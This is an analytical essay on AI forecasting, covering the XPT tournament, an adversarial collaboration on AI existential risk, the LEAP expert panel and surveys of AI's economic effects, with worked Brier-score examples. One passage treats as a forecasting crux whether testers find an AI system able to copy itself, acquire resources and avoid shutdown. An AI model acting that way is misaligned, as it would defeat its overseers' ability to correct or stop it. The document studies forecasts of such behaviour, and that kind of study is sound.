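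Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, not merely to deter one. Its checkable forecasts did badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that they might have done so unnoticed. Pipes later defended the exercise by arguing that the CIA had wrongly assumed that Soviet planners thought like American ones, a claim that is much harder to score than a count of aircraft.

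A rival forecast improves the average only if it offsets the original error. A 1989 internal CIA review found that the agency's estimates since 1974 had generally overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Averaging them with a still higher forecast would have increased the error. Yet adding a more alarmed team seemed sensible in the mid-1970s, because critics had accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet missile deployments. This is a single case, and a team chosen to be less alarmed might have helped. An organiser who picks an AI red team to correct the last round's mistake also risks making the next forecast worse.

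### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave sincere opponents reasons to listen to each other. From June to October 2022, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. The organisers rewarded clear explanations. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), they also rewarded participants for predicting what the other group would say, which should be easier for those who understand that group's best arguments.

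*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

The groups moved further apart on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability fell from 5 to 2.5 percent during the tournament, while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent.

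Critics offered several explanations for the stalemate. Participants had dozens of questions to answer, and one recalled that team discussion had tailed off. Another did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and hadn't had time to absorb them.

### Eight weeks on a single question

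The Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration addressed much of this criticism by focusing on AI. In the XPT, all 11 skeptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

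Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The skeptics read introductory material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind.

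The table shows the forecast probabilities, in percent, of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The figures for all 22 participants follow from those for the two groups.

| | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Mean of all 22 | Median of all 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 25 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| End | 0.12 | 20 | 12.1 | 2.2 |

Debate accounted for little of even this small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited governments' and the public's response to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a point like those raised in the discussions, about how often other species had died out after humans arose. The choice between mean and median affected the combined forecast far more than eight weeks of argument did.

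Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, the answers mostly matched. However, a reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out one concerned participant's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics also had extra reading and spent more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, so the study is a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether skeptics' arguments persuade the concerned.

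### What the cruxes could settle

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair, with one person from each side, was 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce this to 21.5 points on average, closing about 5 percent of the gap. They estimated that a single near-term crux could explain roughly 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement.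 These shares can't be added because they didn't ask how people would react to several answers at once.

An invented pair of forecasters shows what makes a good crux.

| | Chance that testers find the abilities | Catastrophe forecast if they do | Catastrophe forecast if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, now at 25 percent | 60 percent | 35 percent | 10 percent |
| Skeptic, now at 1 percent | 10 percent | 5.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

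The two forecasters are now 24 points apart. If testers find the abilities, the gap grows to 29.5 points, and if they don't, it shrinks to 9.5. Weighting these gaps by how likely each thinks the two results are, the concerned forecaster expects a gap of 21.5 points and the skeptic expects one of 11.5. Both expect the gap to shrink because each expects the result to surprise the other.

Suppose both had put the chance of the finding at 60 percent. A consistent forecaster's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the current forecast. The expected difference between the two people would therefore still be 24 points, even after they learned the answer. The two sides can expect a crux to narrow their gap only if they also disagree about the near-term event. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while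 disagreeing about extinction, so strong near-term cruxes were bound to be hard to find.

The skeptics' low initial forecasts were another limit, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that forecast to 1 percent.

The search did identify the evidence each side was waiting for. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, though they dominate public debate. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

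The groups also disagreed less about whether AI would transform the world than about when. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median forecasts of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent, so the groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 alone would suggest.

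### Why arguments move so few people

Economists and technologists have reached a similar stalemate over growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a dialogue in Asterisk magazine, Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI would break with historical growth rates. Three years later, in August 2026, one of them wrote in Asterisk that people were still having the same debate with the same arguments. Economists mostly expected AI's effect on annual growth to be below 3 percent, while some technologists expected growth as high as 30 percent.

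The article's explanation is that the arguments are weak. People's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI, and a weak argument shouldn't shift them far. Economic models don't help much, because the same model can produce explosive or ordinary growth, depending on its assumptions. The author concedes that the explanation is nearly a tautology if a strong argument means one that changes minds.

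Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, two people can accept the same argument, update correctly and end up further apart. Suppose the evidence behind an argument is twice as likely to exist if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Accepting the argument then doubles the odds a person gives to explosive growth. A superforecaster who starts at 5 percent moves to 9.5 percent, and an AI expert who starts at 25 percent moves to 40 percent, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to about 30. Raising the superforecaster to 25 percent would take evidence more than six times as likely under explosive growth as without it. Moving a skeptic in the adversarial collaboration from 0.12 percent to 20 percent would take a factor of about 200.

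Others think the dispute over growth is easier to resolve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of it to economists' belief that production bottlenecks seriously limit growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces it to three assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test. If that is right, economists and technologists could agree on tests now. The weak economic cruxes in the adversarial collaboration don't count against this, because the dispute there was about extinction, and someone could expect explosive growth and still think extinction unlikely.

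When skilled forecasters hear a case at length and don't change their minds, the case may be weak, or it may just be hard to make. One commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a more elaborate argument, because skeptics can point to the past. Another agreed, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade skilled forecasters is a strong sign that the case for high AI risk isn't good enough. But the skeptics' record is weaker evidence here than it would be for an election forecast, because, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, most evidence of forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

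### Better questions or better forecasts

So far these methods have produced better questions and clearer reasons, but nobody has shown that they produce better AI forecasts. Even if the two sides had converged, their agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right, just as agreement in a Delphi panel doesn't show that the panel is right.

Defenders can reply that the benefit comes later. Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates already rest on probabilities that people rarely state, and that writing them down lets everyone see where each side starts. A crux also commits people to how they will react to future evidence. A skeptic who has said in advance that a METR finding would raise their estimate of the risk fivefold can't easily dismiss that finding afterwards.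 For the invented pair, more than half of the gap would close if the dangerous abilities were not found.

This assumes that people will change their minds as they said they would, which nobody has yet checked on AI risk. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, though they often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. Many of them could also run a study together and see the result, whereas the AI forecasters have to wait to see what happens.

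Most of the cruxes in the AI collaboration don't resolve until 2030, and nobody has yet publicly scored the leading ones. The closest thing to an early result comes from the XPT, where the median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the experts were less wrong, but that doesn't settle who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should trust either side's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

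## Do experts from different fields and regions disagree about AI?

The organisers of the adversarial collaboration knew that their two groups disagreed. An organiser who recruits by profession or country can't be sure that an economist and a computer scientist, or engineers in Toronto and Nairobi, will forecast differently. LEAP is the best test for professions because each month it gives the same questions to people in four professions.

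### How LEAP chose its experts

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers sorted 12 people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI into these four groups. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

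The organisers wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They invited heavily cited computer scientists, economists who publish on AI or attend conferences about it, technical staff at companies that build leading models or have raised a lot of money, and researchers at think tanks working on AI. Recommendations from invitees led to another 172 invitations. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

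### Small differences between fields

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the excess is hard to interpret because the same people's answers appear in many comparisons.

Groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences reliably. A test on two such groups has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of half the standard deviation within a group. By the pilot-survey rule given earlier, mixing two groups that far apart would lower the expected squared error by a sixteenth of the variance within a group. On a panel of ten, averaging leaves a tenth of that variance as random error, so a gain of a sixteenth would be worth having. LEAP's result is therefore consistent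 with a useful difference between professions, but not with separate camps of optimistic engineers and doubtful economists on these questions.

Most of the disagreement is between individuals, whatever their field. On many questions, LEAP asks each expert for a low, a middle and a high estimate. The organisers fit a distribution to each expert's answers and pool the distributions. The pooled variance is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures their uncertainty, plus the variance of their central forecasts, which measures their disagreement. Across all such questions, uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the pooled variance and disagreement for 51 percent. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI to assist with 9 percent or less of American working hours in 2030, and another quarter expected 30 percent or more.

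Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 percent of comparisons. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26 percent and more in 4 percent. Some gaps were large. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 8 percent for the median superforecaster.

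By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Adding superforecasters to make a panel more skeptical can therefore stop working within a year.

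### The pace of AI and its economic effects

People who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about what it will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

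Participants considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people had adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave the probability of each scenario, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes overall and assuming each scenario.

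An example in the paper's appendix uses two invented forecasters. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth if rapid | Annual growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 percent | 8.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| B | 10 percent | 6.0 percent | 2.4 percent |

Overall, A expects growth of 4.4 percent and B expects about 2.8 percent. To measure how much they disagree about pace, the method replaces both forecasters' growth figures with the pooled averages, 7.6 percent for rapid progress and 2.24 percent otherwise. Their forecasts would still be about 4.4 and 2.8 percent, because they assign such different probabilities to rapid progress. This disagreement accounts for 11 percent of the total variance. Disagreement about effects, measured by comparing their growth figures within each scenario, accounts for only 3 percent. The other 86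 percent is each forecaster's own uncertainty, mostly about which scenario will happen.

The real economists showed the opposite pattern. This table gives shares of the total variance in their forecasts, in percent.

| Outcome | Disagreement about pace | Disagreement about effects | Economists' own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 83.6 |
| Growth, 2050 | 0.3 | 19.4 | 80.3 |
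| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 0.2 | 39.7 | 60.2 |

The column for effects may include some disagreement about pace. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, although economists disagreed most about which of these was more likely. Their median growth forecasts for the two differed by only 0.6 points, so combining them probably shifts about 2 percent of the total variance for 2030 from pace to effects, too little to change the conclusion. The problem is worse for 2050 because the scenarios stop at 2030, so any disagreement about the following twenty years of AI progress also counts as disagreement about effects.

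Karger and colleagues conclude that groups differ less from one another than their members do. That is clearly true of overall growth forecasts for 2030, where every group's median was 2.4 or 2.5 percent. It is less true of forecasts that assume rapid progress. LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel in February 2026, with these median answers:

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth to 2030 if rapid | Middle half of growth forecasts |
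|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20 percent | 3.0 percent | 2.8 to 4.8 percent |
| AI industry and policy | 23 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.0 to 6.0 percent |
| Computer scientists | 15 percent | 5.0 percent | 3.5 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 15 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.6 to 4.0 percent |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than the economists did, but expected it to produce considerably more growth. About three quarters of them forecast more growth than the median economist. With over 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

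These gaps suggest that mixing the two professions would help more with forecasts of growth than with forecasts of the chance of rapid progress. If the groups' means differ by as much as their medians, mixing them improves the expected Brier score on the chance of rapid progress by only about 0.0006, compared with choosing one profession at random. For growth under rapid progress, mixing lowers the expected squared error by one squared percentage point, as much as removing a one-point bias would. A panel on AI capabilities might therefore gain little from adding economists, while a panel of economists forecasting AI's effect on growth could gain a lot from adding computer scientists.

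### Why published forecasts look more divided

Published forecasts show much deeper divisions. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from a model by the research group Epoch. Cunningham attributes most of the gap between AI insiders and economists to different expectations about AI itself, a view that Karger and colleagues dispute.

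Cunningham has a good case when it comes to the published papers, because their assumptions about AI differ enormously. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do all work within twenty years, and get growth of 18 percent a year. These are calculations of what would follow from a given level of AI, which the researchers don't necessarily expect. The Epoch model's lead author, for example, has said that he doesn't personally predict 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues instead asked people what they expected, and had them all consider the same levels of AI.

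Coey's explanation, that economists take production bottlenecks more seriously, supports the finding that people disagree more about AI's effects than about its pace. If a product needs ten equally long steps, fully automating five of them only doubles the speed of production, while automating nine makes it ten times faster. Coey cites a paper by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such bottlenecks limit the gain in output to about 4 percent by 2040. Someone who expects AI to take over the last steps soon will forecast far more growth, and whether that disagreement is about AI or economics is partly a matter of definition.

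Selection could also explain why experts look more divided in published writing than in surveys. If the boldest lab researchers and the most cautious economists are the most likely to publish, readers would see two camps even if the two groups' views overlapped widely. Surveys may understate disagreement if they recruit economists who attend AI conferences, who may think more like AI researchers than other economists do. Also, only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry group's median might barely change if those 20 held unusual views.

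Economists' forecasts in the two surveys show how much results depend on recruitment and timing. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance in LEAP but only 10 percent in the survey by Karger and colleagues, a larger gap than the one between economists and computer scientists within LEAP. Superforecasters' medians also differed, at 15 percent in LEAP and 10 percent in the other survey, so some of the gap probably arose because LEAP asked later. Around that time, economists were starting to take seriously a threat to jobs that they had often dismissed, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

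The survey form may also have made the groups' answers more alike. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the historical data shown beside each question. An economist and an engineer who start from the same chart of past growth are likely to give similar answers. An organiser could test this by showing the chart to a random half of the panel.

### Who declines the invitation

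A panel can lose much of its intended variety when invited experts don't take part. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18 percent of the people LEAP invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. Of the 1,640 industry professionals in its sampling pool, 57 (3.5 percent) completed a survey, compared with 11 percent of the policy specialists. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. Famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, made up 11 percent of the economists they had hoped to recruit, but only two of the 69 who took part. Their survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which may not be enough to attract Nobel laureates or senior lab researchers.

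LEAP's organisers correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. This works only if the people in each group who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose half of all lab staff expect rapid progress, but only 4 percent of that half reply because they are busy, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues. Only a quarter of the lab staff who answer will then expect rapid progress, and counting every lab respondent twice doesn't change that share.

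Ideology is another source of imbalance. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, made up 14 percent of LEAP's invitees and 28 percent of its respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the results. But even if the affiliates' forecasts averaged 10 points higher than everyone else's, halving their share from 28 to 14 percent would lower the panel's average by only 1.4 points. The check therefore shows that the panel's overall answer is robust, but it provides little evidence about whether the affiliates think differently.

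### Historians of technology

Neither survey recruited historians as a group. Historians could suggest which past cases to compare AI with (the reference class) and contribute their knowledge of how slowly technologies can be adopted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly.

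The panels have already heard the argument that adoption will be slow and uneven. Economists gave Karger and colleagues this reason more often than any other for expecting modest growth despite powerful AI, and they cited electrification, cars and personal computers. Narayanan is himself a co-author of the LEAP paper. A historian who only repeated the point about electrification would add a forecast with much the same error as the economists'.

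A historian could be more useful by disputing the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. In one of the papers that Cunningham summarises, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe, but 0.8 if it resembles American digital technology around 2000. Goldman Sachs economists put the usual delay between a breakthrough and a productivity boom at about twenty years, so the boom would begin around 2032 if the breakthrough was the deep-learning advances of 2012, or around 2042 if it was the release of ChatGPT. Someone who knows why some technologies spread faster than others could help a panel choose between these dates, or persuade it that neither comparison fits.

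### Machine-learning skeptics

LEAP already includes people who doubt that current methods will go much further. Experts who forecast slow progress wrote that scores were approaching a plateau, that more computing power couldn't overcome the limits of the models' basic design, or that shortages of energy and training data would hold back development. Some thought that even moderate progress would require a new kind of AI. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert expected a best score of 75 percent by the end of 2030. Todd reports that models had reached 94 percent by September 2026, so the doubts about that test were misplaced, but the same people may still be right about energy or adoption.

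People described as AI skeptics can make very different forecasts. Someone who thinks language models can't reason will forecast low test scores for them. Someone who thinks hospitals and law firms will be slow to use them may forecast the same test scores as an enthusiast and differ only on wages or growth. Inviting this second skeptic to a panel on test scores would not add a dissenting forecast. LEAP's computer scientists were more doubtful than its economists about the pace of AI but less doubtful about its effects.

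### Experts outside the West

The best-known evidence that regions differ is a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. This gap is much larger than any LEAP found between professions. But the survey grouped researchers by where they had been undergraduates, so some of the "Asian" respondents may have worked in American labs. It also predates modern language models, which have changed nearly everyone's forecasts, so the gap may no longer exist.

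Newer panels are poorly placed to check. About two thirds of LEAP's respondents lived in North America. Karger and colleagues accepted only economists working for institutions in member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that excludes China, India and all of Africa. Their policy specialists came only from American organisations, and their industry experts only from companies based in the United States or with a significant presence there, which leaves out most staff of Chinese AI firms. Most of the economists in the final sample were European, but a panel of Americans and Europeans can't reveal whether economists in Delhi or Lagos see things differently. (Whether those economists deserve a voice in any case is a separate question.)

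Regional knowledge matters most when the question is about the region. Many of LEAP's questions concern working hours or electricity use in the United States, or sales of drugs approved there, and an expert from Lagos has no obvious advantage in answering them. But local differences could be important in forecasts of AI's global effects. An International Monetary Fund study, also in Cunningham's list, estimates that AI will raise productivity in Luxembourg by 2 percent over five years, more than four times as much as in Romania, because more of Luxembourg's workers are in finance and similar office jobs. Forecasters who know only rich, office-based economies could easily overestimate the gains elsewhere.

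### Recruiting by view or by method

Since job titles predict forecasts so weakly, an organiser might recruit people for their stated views, as the adversarial collaboration did. This guarantees disagreement, but the panel's mean forecast will depend largely on how many people of each view the organiser invites. Views on one question also may not carry over to another. Karger and colleagues found that economists who gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than most predicted slightly higher economic growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of the other economists.

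Recruiting panelists by method avoids fixing the answer in advance and can reveal similarities that affiliations hide. Acemoglu, the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group, published separate forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. All three use the same earlier study's estimate that companies can profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI. If the true share is 46 percent, all three forecasts are too low for the same reason. The European Central Bank's forecast also uses Acemoglu's method. A panel with one economist from each of these four forecasts would look international, but its members could still share most of their error.

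Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence for each input differently, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year, almost ten times his. An organiser who asked only about methods would have counted them and Acemoglu as duplicates. It is therefore worth also asking candidates which evidence they rely on and which number in their calculation they trust least. The organiser can choose the panel from those answers before looking at anyone's forecast.

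## Which groups' AI forecasts proved accurate

Enough AI questions have resolved since 2022 to check which kinds of forecasters were accurate and whether a different mix of forecasters would have done better. The largest scored set comes from the XPT, the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts.

### Thirty-eight questions from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the gap could easily have been due to chance. Educated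 members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. This is good evidence for combining forecasts, but not for mixing experts with superforecasters, because the median of either group alone would also have removed random error.

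Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The combined forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they did not beat extending the trend. The questions favoured both rules, since many of them were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave to the actual outcome of each AI question. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension of long texts.

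| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Mean of the two | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 0.72 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 | 16.1 | 0.70 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 | 31.8 | 0.47 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 0.89 |

On average, superforecasters assigned these outcomes a 9.7 percent probability and experts assigned them 24.6 percent. If each outcome counts as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.82 for superforecasters, 0.58 for experts and 0.69 for an even mix of the two. The mix scores less than 0.01 better than picking one group at random would on average, and 0.11 worse than the experts alone. All three scores are far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50 percent would give.

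The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have known more about AI than the superforecasters. But a general optimism among experts about technology in their own fields would explain both results equally well. An organiser in 2022 could not have known in which field the more optimistic forecasts would prove more accurate. An even mix of the two groups would have forecast $4.00 for hydrogen and been wrong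 by $3.50, while the superforecasters were wrong by $3.00 and the experts by $4.00. Mixing the groups would therefore only have protected the organiser against choosing the less accurate one.

### The olympiad forecast

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with Google DeepMind's system scoring 35 out of 42 points, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions.

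If the superforecasters' 2.3 percent and the experts' 8.6 percent were two people's forecasts, their Brier scores would be 0.977², or 0.955, and 0.914², or 0.835, which average 0.895. Each forecast is 3.15 percentage points from the mean of 5.45 percent, so the spread is 0.0315², or 0.001. By the diversity prediction theorem, the mean forecast would score 0.895 − 0.001 = 0.894.

One forecaster thought the event was nearly four times as likely as the other did, but averaging their forecasts removed only about a thousandth of the error. Both forecasts were far too low, so their average was too.

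The result depends a little on the scoring rule. A logarithmic score penalises confident misses more heavily. It gives the two forecasters penalties of 3.77 and 2.45, an average of 3.11, and gives the mean of their forecasts a penalty of 2.91. Averaging the forecasts therefore reduces the penalty by between 6 and 7 percent, instead of a tenth of one percent. But a forecast of 50 percent would have had a penalty of only 0.69.

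Adding a third forecaster who says 50 percent raises the mean to 20.3 percent and lowers its Brier score from 0.894 to 0.635. About 0.215 of that 0.259 improvement comes from the third forecaster being more accurate than the other two, and only 0.044 from the larger spread. If half of a panel had answered like the first two, the other half would have had to answer almost 95 percent to bring the mean up to 50 percent, and an organiser would have struggled to defend recruiting such people in 2022.

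### Later questions about capabilities

Forecasters in 2025 underestimated progress on the FrontierMath test, even though they knew how fast language models had improved. LEAP's panelists made their forecasts that summer, when the best score was 19 percent. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 31 percent by the end of that year and 55 percent by the end of 2027. The public expected 27 and 38 percent, and superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. The best score was about 41 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

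Few experts were close. Three quarters of them forecast 37.5 percent or less for the end of 2025. An equally weighted average of the median expert and median public forecasts would have missed by 12 points, compared with 10 for the median expert forecast alone.

The median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the leading models before it had solved three between them. The 2026 forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 exceeded it by only about three. Still,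 the median expert had expected a score of 33 percent about five years later than it happened.

By spring 2026, the groups' forecasts were almost identical. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete with 80 percent success, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The best system at the time managed 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers on 8 May when METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours was on track. If he is right, every group's median will be more than two hours too low, so no weighting of the three can correct the error.

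People who believed more strongly in fast progress did better on tests like these. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Of the 421 who answered, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

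| Test | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62 percent | 82 percent |

On FrontierMath, these enthusiasts missed by less than a percentage point, while LEAP's experts missed by ten points despite having six months' more information. Part of the difference may come from the starting scores each group was given. AI Digest told its readers that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24 percent, whereas LEAP showed its participants 19 percent, a result from Epoch's own testing. But some of the enthusiasts' forecasts were also too high and others too low, which suggests that their forecasts of test scores had less error in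 common than those of the XPT groups.

Within this crowd, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Long-run views did not predict accuracy in the XPT either, so balancing a panel by its members' timelines does not balance it by skill.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The median expert in LEAP also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts were similar across all four professions, the superforecasters and the public. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

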